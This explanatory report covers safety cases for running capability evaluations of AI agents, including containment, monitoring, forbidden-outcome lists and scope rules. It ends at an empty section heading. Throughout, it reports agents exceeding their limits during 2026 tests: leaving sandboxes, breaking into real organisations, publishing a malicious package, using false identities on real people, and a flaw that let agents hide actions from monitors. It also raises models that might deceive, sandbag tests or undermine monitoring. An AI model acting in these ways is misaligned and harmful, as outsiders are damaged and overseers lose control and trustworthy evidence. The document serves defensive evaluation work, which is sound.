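# Safety cases for capability evaluations of AI agents: allowed outcomes, forbidden outcomes and testing with restricted means

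## Why testing an AI agent can itself cause harm

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when it tries, rather than what it usually does. Developers and government institutes run these tests on new models, and the results influence who may use a model and under what restrictions. Testing a system that only answers questions carries little risk in itself, but an AI agent runs programs, opens network connections and uses accounts. In 2026, several agents acted during testing on computer systems whose owners had no part in the tests. A safety case for a capability evaluation addresses this problem with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular test is acceptably safe to run under stated conditions.

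### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it plans, uses a tool, sees the result and continues. The model alone produces only text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action, gives the agent its task, tools and limits, and records what it does. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (2026) explains that the harness connects the model to files, accounts and software tools, and so determines which actions the agent can take.

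*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence. Its definition of an agent system covers systems with several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. The guidance calls AI agents "super intelligence" or "SI" agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

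The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* (August 2026) reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a robust sandbox should control which resources an agent can communicate with, both on the local machine and over a network. Most sandboxes have at least one egress path, a route by which data or requests can leave, because agents often need something from outside, such as a software package. The usual compromise is to block everything except the destinations or actions on a list, called an allowlist.

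The sandbox determines what an agent can reach. The scope of a run is the systems, data, actions, credentials and time the agent has permission to use. The agent could harm outsiders wherever the sandbox allows more than the scope permits.

Organisations use the words "harness" and "sandbox" differently. In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on such tests called *Securing AI testing environments*. ASD uses "testing harness" to mean the software around the model together with the controls, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure. It would therefore class a wrong firewall rule as a harness fault, while many evaluators would call it a sandbox fault, so the word "harness" in an incident report can be ambiguous.

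### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

A publicly released model comes with safeguards. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, block others. An evaluator who leaves these safeguards in place measures the model and its safeguards together. If the agent refuses a task, the evaluator does not learn what a determined attacker could get from the same model by getting around the refusal. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore reduce the safeguards or switch them off. ASD wrote its guidance largely for this kind of test. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of agent security and containment, notes that OpenAI ran its maximal cyber evaluation without the classifiers that screen its public products.

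Evaluators also give agents additional means to act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access in its cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real targets outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most evaluation activity about two months later, after a first phase of security work.

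Both choices make sense as measurement, but the same classifier that stops a customer from attacking a company would also have stopped the agent under test. Once it is off, something else has to protect outsiders, and a capability score doesn't measure whether anything does. For example, ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must develop a known software flaw into a working attack. The best result that Siddik lists, as of July 2026, is 157 tasks solved. That number describes the agent's performance under fixed conditions, and how well the test environment contains the agent has to be established separately. Siddik concludes that the evaluation environment is itself part of the security boundary.

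### A test that is also a search

An agent that fails more than four in five tasks, as on ExploitGym, spends much of its evaluation stuck. Testing an agent differs from testing ordinary software mainly because of what the agent does when it is stuck.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), an article from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, contrasts agent evaluation with conventional software testing. A conventional program that fails a test case does not redesign its approach partway through. A developer changes the code before the next round of testing. An agent can fail, revise its approach and try again within a single run. It can plan again, try another tool, look elsewhere for information, delegate part of the work or write a tool that it lacks. Evaluators often encourage this by design, since many harnesses specify the result to achieve and leave the method open. Lu concludes that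 this kind of evaluation is both a measurement and an optimisation process that searches for a path to success.

Suppose an agent's task in an evaluation is to recover a secret from a practice server, but someone has misconfigured the server so that the intended route is closed. An ordinary test program would report a failure and stop, but the agent keeps looking for another route. If the sandbox has an egress path that nobody listed, the agent may try it without any hostile purpose, because it is still under instruction to succeed and the open internet is now useful for the task. For this reason, Lu warns that a simulated environment does not make an evaluation safe if the agent can find a way out of it.

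Lu's article is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it gives no estimate of how often an agent under this pressure will leave its scope. AISI's phrase "a small number of runs" suggests that most runs stay within scope. But an evaluation consists of many runs, and the chance of at least one breach grows with their number. If each run independently has probability *p* of a breach, the probability of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an invented *p* of one in ten thousand, that probability is about 39 per cent for 5,000 runs. Real runs are not independent, because a single configuration error can make a breach possible in every run that shares it. The average breach rate is then a poor guide to the risk of the next batch.

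In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems during training or evaluation. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion column by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, puts the four companies' disclosures between July and October at roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised action, about half of which reached an outside party. Given the source, this count is best read as an order of magnitude. The causes also varied, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* (2026) warns against treating a misconfigured third-party environment and an escape from an internal sandbox as the same kind of incident. The incidents do not independently confirm Lu's argument, since Lu wrote after them and cites them.

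NIST, NSA and CISA now call such events "control incidents", which they define as events in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event that came close counts as a near-miss. The definition covers more than computer break-ins and would also include, for instance, an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to a stranger.

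### Controls in an evaluation and in deployment

Lu's comparison of testing and public use shows why the controls that an agent would have in public use do not work unchanged in testing.

| | During an evaluation | During deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of capabilities | The test looks for abilities and failures that the controls may never have met. | Engineers design controls around assessed abilities, and reassess them when the model, tools or environment change. |
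| Which controls are on | Evaluators may relax selected controls to see the behaviour that these would suppress. | Controls stay on and hold the system to permitted actions and access. |
| Where the controls sit | Protective controls sit outside the boundary under test, so outsiders stay protected when an inner control is off. | Controls sit throughout the system and stop unsafe actions before they do harm. |
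| Observation | Selected high-risk runs may justify fuller records, closer review and a lower threshold for flagging anomalies. | Monitoring has to work at scale, without burying reviewers in false alarms. |
| Intervention | Evaluators may let an expected failure continue inside safe containment. They stop if containment is under threat or the run reaches agreed limits. | Operators block or contain unsafe activity, then escalate, suspend or shut down according to severity and urgency. |

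The safety case depends mostly on where the controls sit. Lu uses the term "nested containment" for an inner sandbox, in which evaluators may relax safeguards, surrounded by an outer boundary that stays in force whatever happens inside. The outer controls can be much simpler than the agent. A network rule that blocks the public internet works whatever the agent is planning, and checking whether a process is still running is easier than solving the process's task. Lu calls this the solve-verify asymmetry and admits that it does not extend to every safety property. For example, it takes judgement to tell whether a message to another agent is harmless coordination or the start of something worse, and a fixed rule will often get it wrong.

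Evaluators can make their worst mistakes in the case in the table's last row, where they let a failure continue. Continuing yields information that stopping early would lose, such as whether the agent finds a second route or recruits another agent. It is defensible only if the outer boundary holds, and in some of the 2026 cases the evaluators wrongly believed that it would. Siddik describes one Anthropic record in which the prompt presented the setting as an offline simulation while the environment had live internet access. Evaluators may therefore let a failure continue only if they have checked the boundary beforehand. Siddik recommends that they list the tools, credentials and egress paths and test those paths before the run, and NIST, NSA and CISA tell them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. ASD also cautions against relying only on prompts or the model's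 built-in safeguards.

None of this removes the central conflict between keeping a test safe and measuring what the agent does. Lu frames it as an engineering question of where evaluators can interrupt, constrain or observe the agent's search without destroying the behaviour they want to measure. If a harness stopped every run at the first unexpected step, the test would be very safe, but evaluators would learn very little from it.

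### Two uses of a safety case

Nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have long used safety cases to justify major decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument about outcomes. It has to show that a system is safe enough in a given setting, whereas a checklist shows only that the developer followed good practice. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to go ahead, and the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Critics say the method can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works.

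A safety case for AI usually uses capability evaluations as evidence that a model is safe to release. For example, the developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and cites the dangerous tasks the model failed in testing. A safety case can also be made for running the evaluation itself. Buhl and colleagues take deployment as their main example but allow that safety cases may also inform development decisions, such as whether to begin a training run. Deciding whether to begin a test run is similar.

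Evaluators cannot defend a test by arguing that the model is too weak to do harm, because the test exists to find out whether it is. The threshold of harm is also lower than the one used by Buhl and colleagues, who concentrate on catastrophes with deaths in the tens of thousands or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in at one company falls far below that threshold, but the safety case for an evaluation must still exclude it. Such a case therefore depends on two kinds of outcome. An allowed outcome is a change in the world that the evaluators have approved in advance. A forbidden outcome is a change that must not occur during the evaluation, even if it would help the agent succeed.

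Arguing that an evaluation is safe is in one respect easier than arguing that a public release is safe. Evaluators choose the machines, the tools, the length of each run and the number of runs, whereas a public release exposes a model to many users with purposes of their own. Evaluators can therefore base their argument on what they have given the agent access to.

### Names for the practices

Two practices for limiting that reach have no settled names, so this report uses descriptive ones, and a literature search for them will find little. A "disposable twin" is a copy of a real system, with synthetic data and credentials, that evaluators destroy after the run. A "reduced-axis test" is a run that restricts one or more of the agent's means, or axes, more tightly than the intended evaluation does. These axes include network access, run length, tools, credentials, computing budget and number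 of agents.

Official guidance and research use terms related to "disposable twin". NIST, NSA and CISA recommend "single-use infrastructure", which is also discarded after use but need not resemble a real system. Researchers look for this resemblance in a "cyber range", a practice network for attack and defence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes such environments as controlled, reproducible approximations of real-world complexity.

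The established principle for restricting means is "least privilege", which is to give the agent only the access its task requires. A reduced-axis test goes further by granting less than the full evaluation will need, so that evaluators learn something before they grant the rest. The closest official wording is in July 2026 advice on agentic AI, where ASD (2026) recommends deploying capabilities progressively, "with autonomy increasing only as confidence and assurance measures mature". That advice is about deployed agents, but the same order of steps suits a test.

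The written statement of scope has several names. NIST, NSA and CISA ask for instructions that identify the "task scope" and any "rules of engagement". Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, list targets, excluded systems, credentials and the "stop conditions" that end the work. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect such limits, pairs the scope statement given to the agent with an "evaluator scope rubric" that human graders and an automated judge can read but the agent cannot. The rubric lists the forbidden surfaces, identities and operations, records exceptions and ties each prohibition to a clause in the agent's instructions.

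## How the safety argument is put together

Evaluators who choose an agent's machines, tools and running time still have to show that those choices keep people outside the test safe. Safety engineers have an established way to do this, called a safety case, but they developed it for equipment far more predictable than an AI agent.

### From nuclear power to AI training

The United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases. Other sectors adopted the method later, including carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. In these industries, engineers start the safety case when they first design a system and keep it up to date until they decommission the system.

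Researchers began to adapt the method to frontier AI in 2024, mostly to decide whether to release a finished model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, and that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

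### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually write a safety case in a structured notation, because gaps are easy to miss in continuous prose. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world. The top-level claims are too broad to prove directly, so the writer breaks them down into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

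Arguments connect the claims, and the template relies on two kinds. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, as when a practice task stands in for a real attack. Decomposition depends on the assumption that the parts cover the whole, and substitution on the assumption that the substitute, here the practice task, is representative. The writer records these assumptions as side-claims. The writer also records defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence.

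The template's case starts with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to individual test scores. It first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts with the easiest risk models, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Practice tasks represent each risk model, and the lowest-level claims are that the AI system scored no higher than the apprentice on these tasks. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case.

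This is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose it as the simplest and best understood kind, and developers at the time largely relied on it. It no longer works for the strongest models in cyber security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports preliminary evidence in August 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The template also mentions control arguments, which hold that a system cannot do the harm given the safeguards around it. An evaluation run needs a control argument. The safeguards are mainly containment and monitoring, because evaluators have often switched off the model's refusals.

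### The top claim for an evaluation run

For an evaluation, the top claim could read as follows:

> The probability that this model, in this environment and under these limits, causes a forbidden outcome during the planned runs is at most *p*, and the consequences of any forbidden outcome will be no worse than a stated bound.

The claim names one version of one model, and *p* covers the whole batch of runs, not a single run.

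Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold because, they argued, nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably for frontier AI, and attaching test results to a number would suggest more rigour than exists. Their objection applies here too, since even a long series of runs without incident can support only a fairly modest figure. The number is still useful as a budget for doubt, because evaluators must then state how much doubt they allow for each part of the argument, and a reviewer can see where they have set it too low. But much of this budget will be expert judgement, and evaluators should label it as such in the safety case.

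People disagree about how large *p* may be, which is an ethical question. Security researcher Sean Heelan argues that developers should train agents only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses, which requires a *p* close to zero. The AI blogger thezvi, who quotes him in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would accept some expected interference if the developer could easily pay for the damage and did so. On this view, the bound on consequences matters at least as much as the probability.

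### Five subclaims

The top claim breaks down into five subclaims:

1. The list of forbidden outcomes is adequate.
2. The environment is as described.
3. The agent cannot cross the boundary, or a crossing has no effect outside.
4. The evaluators would see a crossing and stop it in time.
5. The scope of the runs is no wider than the evidence.

To support the claim that their list of forbidden outcomes is complete, evaluators can carry out a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, and get a review from outsiders. The claim fails if nobody thought of an outcome that should be forbidden. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one of the Anthropic cases, an agent on a simulated exercise published a malicious package to a public software index, from which strangers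 could have installed it. A list that forbade only break-ins at other companies would not have covered this.

Evidence about the environment has to come from measurements taken before and during every run. Raftari argues that evaluators must check network routes, credentials and whether any fictional target shares its name with a real organisation, since the statement "no internet access" is not a control. In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during an evaluation by the testing company Irregular. The supposedly closed environment had an internet connection, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company. Raftari treats the details as provisional because the public record consists of press reports and statements to journalists.

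A clean record of past evaluations supports the safety claim only if the evaluators can show that they searched all of it. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation sessions and led it to disclose three incidents. The company later found a fourth in sessions that the review had left out.

Evaluators support the claim that the boundary holds by attacking their own containment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the models found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own environment and resumed training on 1 October. The fixes strengthen the claim, but the engineers who built the defences had missed these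 flaws, and others may remain.

The second half of the claim is a fallback. If only another sealed network with invented data lies beyond the first boundary, a crossing harms nobody. A single real credential or shared service left inside can defeat this fallback. In the OpenAI case, agents in separate runs exchanged messages through a shared package service, which also became part of their route out.

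The claim about detection and stopping compares how long the evaluators need to react with how long the agent needs to do harm. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. If each step took the full time allowed, a forbidden action could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

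An hour would have been short enough in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging but limited evidence, since OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what had happened. In a new case from September, the monitors flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

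The claim can fail in several ways. An agent may need only minutes to do harm, so Raftari recommends comparing reaction times with the shortest observed time to a harmful effect. People may also see a warning and carry on. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious scanning on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, but the evaluation continued. The monitoring may also miss some actions. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

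The safety argument includes a claim that the existing evidence covers the planned run. Evidence from one agent working for an hour does not cover fifty agents working for a week, so evaluators compare the planned run, item by item, with the runs that produced the evidence. Raftari proposes an authorisation record that links the model version, targets, tools, credentials, network routes, duration, budget, monitoring, stop conditions and responsible people. A change to any of these can invalidate the claim, even one that looks minor, such as a newer version of the model.

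### Estimating a capability before measuring it

The boundary claim depends on how capable the agent is, which the evaluation is meant to measure. An earlier test may not establish this either. Anthropic describes a hypothetical safety-case scenario in which a developer cannot rule out that its model could deliberately underperform in capability tests or undermine monitoring. A low score from such a model would be weak evidence that its sandbox is strong enough.

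A safety case can assume the worst plausible capability instead of estimating what the particular model can do. Raftari advises testers to assume that the agent can discover weaknesses in the harness, and to call the containment successful only if harmful effects stay bounded while the agent keeps searching. Someone still has to decide what is plausible. A team that assumed an agent could use only publicly known flaws would have been wrong about the agents that OpenAI set against its own defences. But a sufficiently pessimistic assumption rules out every test with a live connection, including tests meant to show what an attacker with internet access could do.

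Extrapolation from earlier models gives a more specific estimate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a practical version, in which OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with checkpoints, the saved intermediate versions of a model in training. OpenAI makes this "subject to a safety analysis", because an attack on a sandbox is itself a dangerous capability test. The argument is therefore still circular, since the test needs its own safety analysis, though for a weaker model. A successor can also behave worse than its predecessor. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to exceed its authorised scope.

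Evaluators can also start with smaller runs. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. Small runs limit the damage an agent can do while evaluators gather evidence, but they may end before the agent shows the behaviour evaluators need to assess.

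The three replies work better together. The first run can be so restricted that the safety case holds even on the worst assumption. Its results then support a slightly less restricted run, after a check, or gate, so extrapolation has to cover only one short step at a time. The circularity remains, since nobody can prove that the next step is short enough, but an error should do less harm in a short step than in a long one.

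### How layers combine

A safety case for an evaluation usually relies on several layers of protection, and the benefit of adding layers depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If three layers each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that one administrator account controls all three layers, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that a problem with the account disables them all. The layers then fail together at least 5 per cent of the time, fifty times as often as before. Each layer can still fail 10 per cent of the time, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. Adding a fourth layer under the same account would leave the risk of all the layers failing together at about 5 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a problem with the account would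 roughly halve that risk.

Raftari offers two rules for combining the layers' scores into one overall assurance score, *A*. Evaluators give each of six areas (scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response) an assurance score *b* between 0 and 1. The minimum rule takes the lowest score, *A* = min *b<sub>i</sub>*, because one very weak layer can dominate the system. The product rule multiplies the scores, *A* = *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>…*b<sub>n</sub>*, and Raftari reserves it for layers whose failures are approximately independent.

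With three layers at 0.9, the minimum rule gives 0.9, the product rule gives 0.729, and the earlier calculation for independent layers gives 0.999. The product is the probability that every layer holds, which matters when each layer is indispensable, while 0.999 is the probability that at least one holds, which matters when any single layer would prevent harm. Both of Raftari's rules are therefore conservative for layers that back each other up, and the product rule lowers the score whenever evaluators add an imperfect layer, even a useful one. The minimum rule identifies the weakest area but gives the same score whether one area is weak or all six are. Neither rule accounts for failures with a shared cause, and Raftari warns that evaluators have to measure correlated failures separately.

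Of the five subclaims, those about the boundary and the monitoring back each other up, because harm occurs only if the agent crosses the boundary and nobody stops it in time. The claims about the forbidden list, the environment and the scope have no backup. Whether or not the failures are independent, the probability that the argument fails somewhere is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of those three claims is false, plus the probability that the boundary and the monitoring fail together. With invented values of 1 per cent for each of the three claims and 0.1 per cent for the joint failure, this limit is 3.1 per cent. Making the joint failure ten times rarer lowers it only to 3.01 per cent. With figures like these, evaluators would gain more from rechecking the forbidden list and the environment's configuration than from strengthening the sandbox.

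Raftari's framework is untested, but it comes with seven hypotheses, an experimental design and a statement of what would count against it, such as evidence that conventional controls perform equally well at lower cost. Until someone runs the experiments, a score of 0.9 for readiness to respond is an opinion rather than a measured frequency.

### What OpenAI asks a safety case to cover

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal is the most detailed public statement by a developer on what a safety case for a training run should contain. It covers reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment of models. Much of it also applies to evaluations, which likewise let an agent act in a sandbox. OpenAI groups its guidelines under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents.

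The technical safeguards concern alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, The Indian Express reports that developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit the test environment and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning. For containment, OpenAI asks for repeated attacks on the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could access. Monitoring should catch nearly all misaligned actions, and developers should store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

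IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, describes the operational guidelines. Under these, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should have a veto. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines also call for written dissents, in the form of "pre-mortems" describing how the run could go wrong, and for an account of the remaining risk. After an incident, developers should look for the root cause and publish what they find.

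thezvi considers the list good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempts to count as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. His doubt is fair, because most of the items are practices. A record that a team attacked its sandbox for two weeks, for instance, does not establish how likely an escape remains. OpenAI itself describes safety cases as an aspiration and these guidelines as a first version.

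### Criticisms and replies

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases use the name of an engineering method but omit much of its content. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and testing confirms only part of that safety. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues add that if the older industries' techniques do not carry over to AI, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason to use them for AI.

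An evaluation case partly meets this objection, since its authors write it before the run, when they can still change the test design. But it covers only one episode in a model's development, and Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting the argument into a separate case for each stage. A sensible response is to carry evidence forward, so that an escape attempt during training becomes a defeater in the case for the next evaluation.

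Another criticism is that safety cases turn into paperwork. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety". They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that developers who prepare a proper safety case do what Greenblatt asks, because they collect evidence about risk throughout development.

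That answer depends on the organisation being willing to act on bad news. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies were not being careful enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he sees the problem as one of culture rather than a missing rule.

Outside reviewers offer some protection against a document that only confirms what its authors already believe. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to test four claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may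 not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Unstated assumptions are harder to deal with. Interpreting a capability score usually involves assuming that the tasks resemble real ones and that the model performed as well as it could. The claims-arguments-evidence form is meant to make such assumptions explicit as side-claims, but writers can state only the assumptions they notice. Feakins and colleagues found a gap of this kind in the 2024 cyber template, which supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. That argument would have had to state that monitoring will catch a new kind of attack before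 it does serious harm, which readers could then have challenged.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method can be applied to highly capable AI until scientists understand such systems better. Safety engineers begin by defining the boundary between the system and its environment, and they argue only that the system is safe under specified conditions and in its intended use. Long contends that applying these steps to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Evaluators can at least set the boundary around machines they control, but in several of the 2026 incidents the agent's access did not end at the boundary they had set.

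## Writing down the allowed and forbidden outcomes

Evaluators can hold an agent to a boundary only if they have described that boundary precisely. The safety case's first subclaim is that their list of forbidden outcomes is adequate. They write the list before the run, when they have no result to defend.

### Outcomes, actions and methods

An outcome is a changed state of the world, such as a copy of a stranger's customer records on the evaluators' disk. An action is a single step by the agent, such as one web request. A method is a way of combining actions to get a result, such as guessing passwords until one works.

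Several methods can produce the same outcome. According to the press reports that Raftari compares, Google's Gemini entered three real organisations' systems in May 2026, guessing a password in one case and using credentials from public repositories in the other two. A rule against entering any system outside the test would have covered all three break-ins, while a rule against guessing passwords would have covered only one. The broader rule would also cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

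Method bans can also forbid too much. On a practice server, guessing a password may be the skill under test, so a general ban would spoil the measurement without protecting anyone. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, argue that a security agent should keep its offensive ability inside an authorised engagement and that its operator should deny it that ability everywhere else. A rule can make this distinction only if it refers to what the agent affects.

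*ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test websites for security flaws, has hard rules that mostly forbid methods, including sub-agents, brute-force scanners, long background jobs and several attack techniques. An agent that read a stranger's records through one ordinary web request would break none of these rules, only a separate one that confines it to the declared web address and the pages under it.

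The rule "Do not escape from the sandbox" forbids one route to an unwanted outcome rather than the outcome itself. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, of the incidents public by early August 2026, only the one at Hugging Face involved a breakout. In the others, the agents had internet access by mistake or because the evaluators had given it to them, and they still did things that nobody wanted.

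A list of permitted addresses can leave a gap too. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies automatic checks on an agent's tool calls, includes an agent with read-only permission to review a helpdesk website. The agent can find and reach an address on the site that reassigns a ticket to a new owner, but using it changes a record. *ScopeJudge* concludes that no fixed list of addresses could have covered this case in advance. A ban on changing a ticket's owner covers it.

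Rules about actions are still useful because a program can check an action before it takes effect, while an outcome may become visible only afterwards. Evaluators can derive these rules from the forbidden outcomes. For example, to prevent changes to outside systems, they can block every connection to an address that isn't on an approved list.

Attempts need their own rule, because an agent that tries to enter a stranger's server and fails has changed nothing. One criterion in *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety in organisations, counts only a completed change as unsafe, so an agent may discuss, plan, draft or request approval for a consequential operation. *ScopeBench* is stricter and counts a call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the server returns an error, though it does not count private reasoning about such a call. The stricter rule suits a safety case better,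 because a failed attempt is evidence about what may happen in the next run. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of unsafe behaviour in personalised agents, likewise warns graders against rating a run as safe just because nothing bad happened.

### Rules of engagement for human testers

Companies that hire people to attack their own systems have long needed documents like this. David and colleagues give an invented engagement letter that they consider typical of real ones. It permits tests of every subdomain of one web domain, using only two kinds of read request. It forbids local file operations, caps the total at 10,000 requests and requires that findings go only to the operator's dashboard.

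The letter leaves several cases unclear. A subdomain may lead to servers that belong to another company, or to a private internal address. A page within the domain may redirect the tester to a different domain. David and colleagues handle the redirect by judging each request separately. The contract permits the request for the original page, which is in scope, but forbids the request to the new domain, which is not.

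A human tester who faces such a question can call the client, and knows without a written rule that breaking into an unrelated company is a crime. Evaluators can't rely on an agent to fill gaps in the rules this way. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents with internet access used false identities to approach real people. Anthropic commented that the test had set no specific restrictions on the agents' internet use (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*).

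The two kinds of test also differ in who has given consent. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) stresses that in a paid engagement the boundary belongs to the client, who owns the target and has agreed to the attack. In most evaluations the target is fictional and no outsider has agreed to anything, so every real system is out of scope unless its owner has given permission. An agent under evaluation may also be able to raise its score by reaching the scorer, and hundreds of copies may be running at once, whereas a human tester has little reason to interfere with the client's grading and usually works on one engagement at a time. An evaluation's specification therefore needs entries that an ordinary engagement letter can leave out.

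Formal wording alone does little to make agents comply. *ScopeBench* tested eight models with the same limits written in two forms, a casual message and a formal brief with sections for targets in scope, targets out of scope and rules of engagement. The form made no significant difference to how often agents broke the limits, which they did in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model. These rates are high partly because the task was impossible to complete within the limits, so they are better treated as upper bounds for tests that have a permitted solution. A detailed specification is useful mainly because other people and programs can check the agent's behaviour against it.

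### What the specification contains

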